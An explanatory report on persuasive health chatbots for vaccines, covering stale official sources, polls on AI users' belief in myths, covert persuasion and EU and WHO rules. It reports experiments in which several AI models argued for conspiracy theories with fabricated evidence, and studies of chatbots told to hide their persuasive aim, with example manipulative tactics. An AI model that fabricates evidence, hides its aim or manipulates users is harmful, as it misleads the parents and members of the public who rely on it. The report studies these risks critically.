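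For settled general claims, an agency can store answers that experts have approved, as the makers of VIRA did and as the Maryland team plans to do for HPV. The evidence on vaccines and autism is unlikely to change quickly, and if it did, a person should decide how to rewrite the answer. Answers about schedules, prices and clinic hours need current sources and should show the country and date of the guidance. Chatbots should probably pass questions about contraindications to a nurse or doctor, at least until someone has properly tested how well they answer them.

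Developers can also have software compare each official page with the last approved version and hold back any changed passage until an expert has read it. This would have caught the autism revision within a day. It takes staff time, but much less than checking every conversation.

The other obvious protection is to add independent sources. ABC 17 News lists several organizations with accurate information on vaccines and autism, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. The chatbot should not simply go with the majority, though, because health websites copy from one another and ten pages may all be based on the same original. Where trusted sources disagree with the government, the chatbot could report the disagreement and explain what the studies found.

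Somebody has to choose a chatbot's sources, and a parent who trusts Kennedy will see the choice as political. A state health department or a hospital can choose them despite that objection. A chatbot run by Kennedy's own department probably can't contradict the CDC for long, however good its software is.

Both large HPV trials gave American parents CDC material before the agency revised its page on autism in November 2025, when its pages on the subject still matched the scientific consensus. The revised page isn't about HPV, so a CDC pamphlet on that vaccine may be as good as before. But some doctors told CIDRAP News that the agency could no longer be trusted, while parents who doubt vaccines may now trust it more. The Maryland trial will compare its chatbot with a CDC pamphlet, and these changes in trust alone could lead to a different result from the earlier trials.

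### Do people who use chatbots believe more myths?

KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 American adults online and by telephone from 7 to 31 May 2026 about four false claims. The table shows some of the differences it found.

| Groups compared | False claim | Share who call it "probably" or "definitely" true |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for health advice weekly / never | MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism | 35% / 20% |
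| Use social media for health advice weekly / never | Same | 37% / 16% |
| Parents who skipped or delayed vaccines / kept up to date | Same | 57% / 30% |
| No trusted health care provider / has one | COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 46% / 24% |

About 20% of adults ask AI for health advice at least weekly, which would be roughly 500 people in the survey. A 15-point gap between them and people who never do is too large to be explained by sampling error. Weekly users were also more likely to believe myths about mRNA vaccines. The association remained when KFF controlled for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship.

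These controls rule out some simple explanations, such as chatbot users being younger, but not others. KFF does not list having a trusted provider among the controls for AI use, though it matters a good deal for belief in myths. In an earlier KFF poll, from March 2026, 18% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was lacking a regular provider, and 19% said a major reason was the cost of seeing one.

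By a rough calculation, the lack of a trusted provider could explain nearly half of the 15-point gap. Suppose that 40% of weekly AI users have no trusted provider, compared with 10% of people who never use AI for health, and that lacking one raises belief in the autism claim by 22 points, as it does for the claim about COVID-19 deaths. The difference in providers would then produce a gap of about 7 points (0.30 × 22). Heavy use of social media could account for some of the rest, since people who ask AI about their health every week may well look on social media too.

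Cause and effect could also run the other way. A mother who hears from a friend that the MMR vaccine causes autism may ask a chatbot because the claim worries her. KFF asked about beliefs and AI use in the same survey, so it can't show which came first. Unsure people also have more reason to look things up, and people who use AI for health information at least occasionally were somewhat more likely to be in what KFF calls the "mixed middle", those who believe some of the myths, reject others and are unsure about at least half of them.

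The poll is even compatible with chatbots reducing belief in myths. If 40% of the weekly users would have believed the autism claim without AI, and chatbots had corrected some of them, the poll would still find that 35% of weekly users believed it, compared with 20% of people who never ask. Chatbots could also have increased belief, since some people may have used less accurate ones or asked leading questions, and the poll did not record people's questions or the answers they got. To measure the effect, researchers would have to encourage a random half of a large sample to take their health questions to a chatbot, then compare the two halves' beliefs some months later.

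The same poll gives an early indication of the CDC revision's effect on the public. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) had warned that the new language could create ambiguity that people spreading rumours online could exploit. In April 2025, 63% of adults had heard the autism claim, compared with 66% in May 2026, a difference within the margin of error. Belief in the claim had not changed notably either. But KFF asked whether MMR vaccines have been *proven* to cause autism, so someone who had accepted the CDC's new position that a link is merely possible could still have answered "probably false".

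## Could persuasive health chatbots be misused or undermine free choice?

The Pennsylvania team instructed GPT-4o to "very effectively persuade parents" to vaccinate. Someone who wanted parents to refuse would need to change only a few words of that instruction. No trial seems to have tested an anti-vaccine chatbot on parents, and an ethics committee would probably not allow one. But experiments with other false beliefs suggest that many models can argue for such beliefs about as persuasively as against them when allowed to make things up.

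Official chatbots raise a different problem. Even when everything they tell people is true, a parent may not know that the developers want to change her mind. In an experiment on British politics, telling people they were talking to an AI did not change how much it persuaded them, but telling them what it was trying to do cut the effect by about half. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told they are talking to an AI, but not that it is meant to persuade them.

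### Arguing for false beliefs

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. The table shows how far average belief moved on a 100-point scale, and how many of the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
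|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, nearly all safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

For the first two versions of GPT-4o, the gap between the two directions could easily be due to chance. One person who talked to the standard version was 49% confident at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

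This goes against the hope that a chatbot would be less persuasive when arguing for something false. However, very large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. People were also much more willing to post against a theory after hearing the case against it than to post in its favour after hearing the case for it.

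#### What safeguards can do

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and hardly affected its success at refuting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory using only accurate arguments, it did not argue for the theory at all and often argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average in those cases.

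When GPT-4o did argue for the theory under this instruction, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, because a model can mislead people with true statements. A chatbot could truthfully tell a mother that thousands of people have reported health problems after an HPV vaccination. If it didn't add that anyone can file a report and that a report doesn't show the vaccine caused the problem, she would probably draw the wrong conclusion. The CDC's statement that studies "have not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism misleads in a similar way, and an instruction to be accurate would not reliably stop a chatbot from repeating it.

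GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually did not promote the theories when instructed to. It argued against them in 62.5% of those conversations and refused outright in another 16%, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three models usually complied, and somebody planning an anti-vaccine campaign would pick one of those. Researchers who have tried setting up commercial models to spread health disinformation have also found that some comply readily and others often refuse. Newer versions, which may behave differently, have since replaced all the models in the table.

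#### Whether a correction undoes the harm

After each conversation in which the model promoted a theory, the researchers told the participant that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

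These corrections worked under very favourable conditions. They came immediately, reached every participant, and addressed the exact claims each person had just read. A mother misled by an anonymous chatbot in March may turn down the school's vaccination session in April without ever learning that she was misled. People who have just learned that an experiment deceived them may also temporarily overreact against the theory.

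User complaints would not necessarily expose a misleading chatbot either. In the first two experiments, people found the model more collaborative when it argued for their theory, and more of what it told them was new. Their trust in generative AI also rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 when the model argued against the theory. They had picked theories they found half plausible, so the misleading model was partly agreeing with them. A chatbot that argued against a vaccine would similarly be partly agreeing with a parent who already leaned against it.

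#### How far this applies to vaccines

The people in these experiments were undecided, as many hesitant parents are. But parents can also ask a doctor about vaccines, while few people know an expert they could ask about chemicals from aircraft.

An anti-vaccine chatbot has an easier task than an official one, because a parent who decides to wait doesn't have to do anything. The practical obstacles that stop parents from vaccinating even when they intend to would not stop a parent who had been persuaded to delay.

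A company or government that controlled a popular general chatbot could do far more damage than an activist with a website, because of the number of people who use it. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to an editorial reposted in HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). If one in 100 of them asked about a vaccine, and a slanted answer changed the decision of one in 100 of those, 23,000 people would be affected in a week.

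### Informing, persuading and manipulating

The mother of a twelve-year-old might tell a health department's chatbot that she has read that the HPV vaccine can cause infertility and that she would rather wait a few years.

A chatbot that only informs her would explain what studies of the vaccine and fertility have found and list the known side effects. It would also say that the vaccine works best before a person is exposed to the virus, and explain how waiting would affect the number of doses needed. She could use this information to decide for or against vaccination.

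A persuasive chatbot might give the same facts and then argue for a conclusion: "The health department recommends having it now. Waiting has no known benefit for your daughter, and she would be unprotected in the meantime." The mother can see what the department wants and question its reasons.

A chatbot manipulates a mother if it bypasses her judgment or succeeds only because she doesn't notice what it is doing. It might invent a statistic about how many mothers at the school have booked the vaccine. It might ask whether she could forgive herself if her daughter got cancer, and press harder because her messages sound anxious. It could also introduce itself as a neutral source, then make only true statements but leave out the side effects.

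Empathy is harder to classify. Sehgal and colleagues counted persuasion strategies in 449 of their HPV conversations and in the government pages. On their measure, expressions of empathy averaged 0.61 for the chatbots and 0.04 for the pages, while active listening averaged 0.97 for the chatbots and 0 for the pages. The pages scored higher on evidence, at 2.07 versus 1.12.

When a nurse tells a mother "I understand why this worries you", the mother learns something about the nurse, whereas the same sentence from a chatbot is mostly a matter of style. This warmth does little harm if it keeps the conversation polite, but it looks more like manipulation if it leads her to trust the chatbot's answers for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. There is hardly any evidence that a warm manner persuades by itself, so an agency would probably lose little by toning it down.

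### Is a hidden aim wrong when the facts are true?

Some philosophers object to covert influence because it hides its purpose. People use what they know about a speaker's purpose to judge what the speaker leaves out. If an independent mechanic checks a car and doesn't mention the gearbox, a buyer can assume it is fine, but the buyer learns very little from the same omission by a car dealer.

A mother who thinks a chatbot is neutral will assume it hasn't left out anything important. If its developers have told it to persuade her, she has less reason to assume this, but she doesn't know that. Her decision then rests partly on a false belief about the chatbot's purpose, which the developers could have corrected. On this argument, they have wronged her even if everything the chatbot said was true, the vaccine was the right choice and she is glad she agreed to it.

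One reply is that doctors recommend vaccines all the time without first announcing that they are trying to persuade, and few people think this wrongs the parents. The evidence also strongly favours the HPV vaccine, so a chatbot that gave both sides equal space would mislead parents more than one that recommended it. And the daughter is the one who might get cancer, so the mother's freedom to decide isn't the only thing that counts.

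These are good reasons for a chatbot to recommend the vaccine, but not for it to hide that it is doing so. Parents know that paediatricians recommend vaccines, and they can ask a paediatrician why, get a second opinion or make a complaint. The daughter's interests may justify some pressure on her mother, but governments that think so can require vaccination for school, which parents can see and challenge.

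The Pennsylvania team described AI to parents as neutral, but those parents had at least agreed to take part in a study. If a health department copied the team's introductory screen and hidden instructions for its own website, visitors would not have given even that consent.

It might not need covert persuasion anyway, since the chatbot in Chaco, Argentina, raised vaccinations with practical help and reminders alone.

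### What disclosure does to persuasion

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant talked to the same OpenAI model about one of 60 policy issues. The model followed the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments to argue for a policy, and it was told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

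One group got no notice. A second saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner during it. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

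The label had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. This is probably because people learned nothing new from it. Even without a label, 98% to 99% knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. *Just the facts* had already found that a debunking conversation still works when people know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds, so it makes sense that disclosing the aim weakened the effect without removing it.

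The result also matters to the ethical argument. If people change their minds only half as much once they know the chatbot's aim, knowing it affects how they judge what the chatbot tells them. Some may have become too suspicious, though, and discounted good evidence.

Disclosure would not necessarily halve the effects found in the vaccine trials. The card revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which would make almost anyone wary, and a health agency has no need to give that instruction. Earlier research also suggests that disclosure adds little when people can already tell that someone is trying to persuade them, and many parents would assume that a health department favours vaccines. But that awareness may not be enough, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and revealing the chatbot's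 instructions still made a large difference.

If disclosure halved the immediate effect in Pennsylvania, the default chatbot's 12.1-point gain would shrink to about 6 points, well below the 13.5 points for the government pages. Those pages openly come from a health agency, so they would probably lose less. To compare a chatbot fairly with a leaflet, researchers should therefore tell parents what the chatbot is for. Otherwise, part of its effect may depend on parents not knowing its purpose, which an honest agency would have to disclose.

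### What a discovered campaign could cost

Health agencies cannot assume that the public trusts them. In KFF's polls, the share of American adults who trusted the CDC for reliable vaccine information fell from more than 60% in 2023 to about half in late 2025.

The evidence on trust in AI is mixed. In a 2024 KFF poll, most adults were not confident that chatbots' health information was accurate. Redacción Médica's *La ‘pandemia’ de los chatbots de salud* (2026), an article on OECD findings, quotes the observation that people often consider health chatbots as reliable as doctors. Both can be true because people may doubt chatbots in general but believe the one that has just given them a clear answer. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more in whichever direction the model argued, though frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

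An agency that secretly used this trust would risk its reputation. If 50,000 parents talked to its chatbot and their intention to vaccinate was 3.7 points higher after 45 days, as with the default chatbot in Pennsylvania, the total gain would be 185,000 points. If a newspaper then revealed the hidden instructions and a million parents heard about it, an average fall of less than 0.2 points among them would cancel that gain. Parents who had trusted the agency on other vaccines might lose confidence in those too.

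The British experiment gives some support to this worry. People who saw the instructions thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and favoured tougher penalties for it, by about a third of a point on each measure. They also found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier.

These are modest changes, and participants learned the aim before the conversation. Finding out afterwards could be worse, because they would already have acted on the advice. The experiment also used an unnamed campaign for a policy, so it can't show how much goodwill a familiar health agency would lose. The agency's existing goodwill might protect it, or might mean it has more to lose.

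No vaccine trial seems to have tested what happens when a chatbot's hidden aim is exposed. The falls in confidence in the three-site Asian trials were unrelated to any such exposure.

A trial could fairly easily test whether it matters when parents learn the chatbot's aim. Researchers would tell one group beforehand, another a week afterwards and a third only at the end of the study, then compare the parents' trust in the agency and their vaccination records over the following months. The reactions of the parents' friends might matter as much, since most people who heard about a real scandal would never have used the chatbot.

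Expert advice is consistent with this but does not replace such a trial. ReliefWeb's *Responsible AI use can advance risk communication and infodemic management in emergencies* reports that a panel of 54 experts from 27 countries saw real promise in AI for tailoring health messages. Cristiana Salvi of WHO's European office added that innovation "should never come at the cost of trust or safety."

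### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required anyone who provides a chatbot in the EU to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious from the context. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that this applies whatever the system's risk category. A vaccine chatbot built on an LLM would need a clear notice at the start of the conversation. A chatbot that only offers a menu of prewritten answers probably would not count as AI, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

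The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that other software can recognize it. A parent would not learn anything from this mark, because it is meant for software. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) presents these duties as a way of "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". They should help when a chatbot could be mistaken for a nurse, but the British experiment suggests they will do little about persuasion by a chatbot that users already know is AI.

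A company that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so a health ministry might face no fine.

#### The ban on manipulation

A separate part of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI outright. compliancehub.wiki lists the ban as unchanged by the EU's later amendments. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold:

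- the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision
- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- it causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

An official HPV chatbot with a hidden aim might meet the first two conditions. It would rarely meet the third, because vaccination is safe for nearly everyone it would talk to. A chatbot would meet the third condition if it pressured a mother into getting a live vaccine for a child whose illness made the vaccine dangerous.

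An anti-vaccine chatbot that invented evidence would come much closer to falling under the ban, because a child who misses the measles vaccine can become seriously ill. But a regulator would have to find out who runs it and show that harm was likely, which could be difficult if the operator were anonymous and outside the EU.

The ban mainly targets harmful manipulation, and the notice rule is meant to protect people who don't realize they are talking to a machine. A truthful chatbot that conceals its purpose could comply with both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require ads to name their sponsor and explain how they use any personal data for targeting. Those rules do not currently apply to chatbots.

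### What WHO recommends

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) lists manipulation among the risks when patients use AI models, and warns that chatbots may persuade people to act against their own interests or well-being. It covers models that work with text, images and other data, including the LLMs behind chatbots, but it is guidance that governments and developers can ignore without penalty.

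For a vaccine chatbot, following the guidance would mean at least the following:

- The chatbot would tell parents that a machine had written its answers, and remind them of it.
- The developers would assess its effects on ethics, human rights, safety and data protection. Independent auditors would check the assessment before and after launch, and the public could read it.
- Data protection rules would cover anything a parent typed, such as a daughter's medical history.
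- The agency would warn users prominently about known risks and about any errors that had harmed people. If necessary, it would withdraw the chatbot.
- Parents could use it in their own language, and its price would not put it out of reach.

WHO also wants governments to use consumer protection law against manipulation. It suggests such laws could stop chatbots from using phrases like "I think" or "I suggest", which might lead people to see human qualities in the chatbots. That would rule out much of the sympathetic style in the Pennsylvania conversations.

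According to the guidance, a chatbot that gives medical advice would probably count as a medical device in the EU and the United States, and its makers would then have to show that it works as they claim. WHO recommends that regulators ask for evidence from randomized trials. The existing vaccine trials would only partly meet that standard, because they mostly measured whether parents changed their minds or vaccinated, not whether the chatbot gave safe advice for people with unusual medical histories.

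WHO runs its own health chatbot, S.A.R.A.H., which *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* describes as a generative AI assistant. According to entries by Pujari (2026) on a WHO portal, such assistants may provide health information to the public, but AI may give medical advice only if health professionals have verified it. A chatbot could therefore explain what the HPV vaccine prevents, but a nurse would have to check an answer such as "your daughter needs one more dose".

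WHO (2026) published recommendations in September for ethics committees that review health research involving AI. A committee reviewing a trial of a vaccine chatbot could ask whether parents are told in the consent form that the chatbot will try to persuade them, whether they learn its instructions afterwards, and who will respond to parents who are upset.

An agency that wanted to do more than the current rules require could state the chatbot's purpose in the notice. The notice might say, "This is an AI run by the health department. The department recommends the HPV vaccine, and the AI will explain why. It can make mistakes, and you can speak to a nurse instead." Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice is only as reliable as the organization that writes it. They want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit, so that an inspector could compare the notice with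 the chatbot's instructions.
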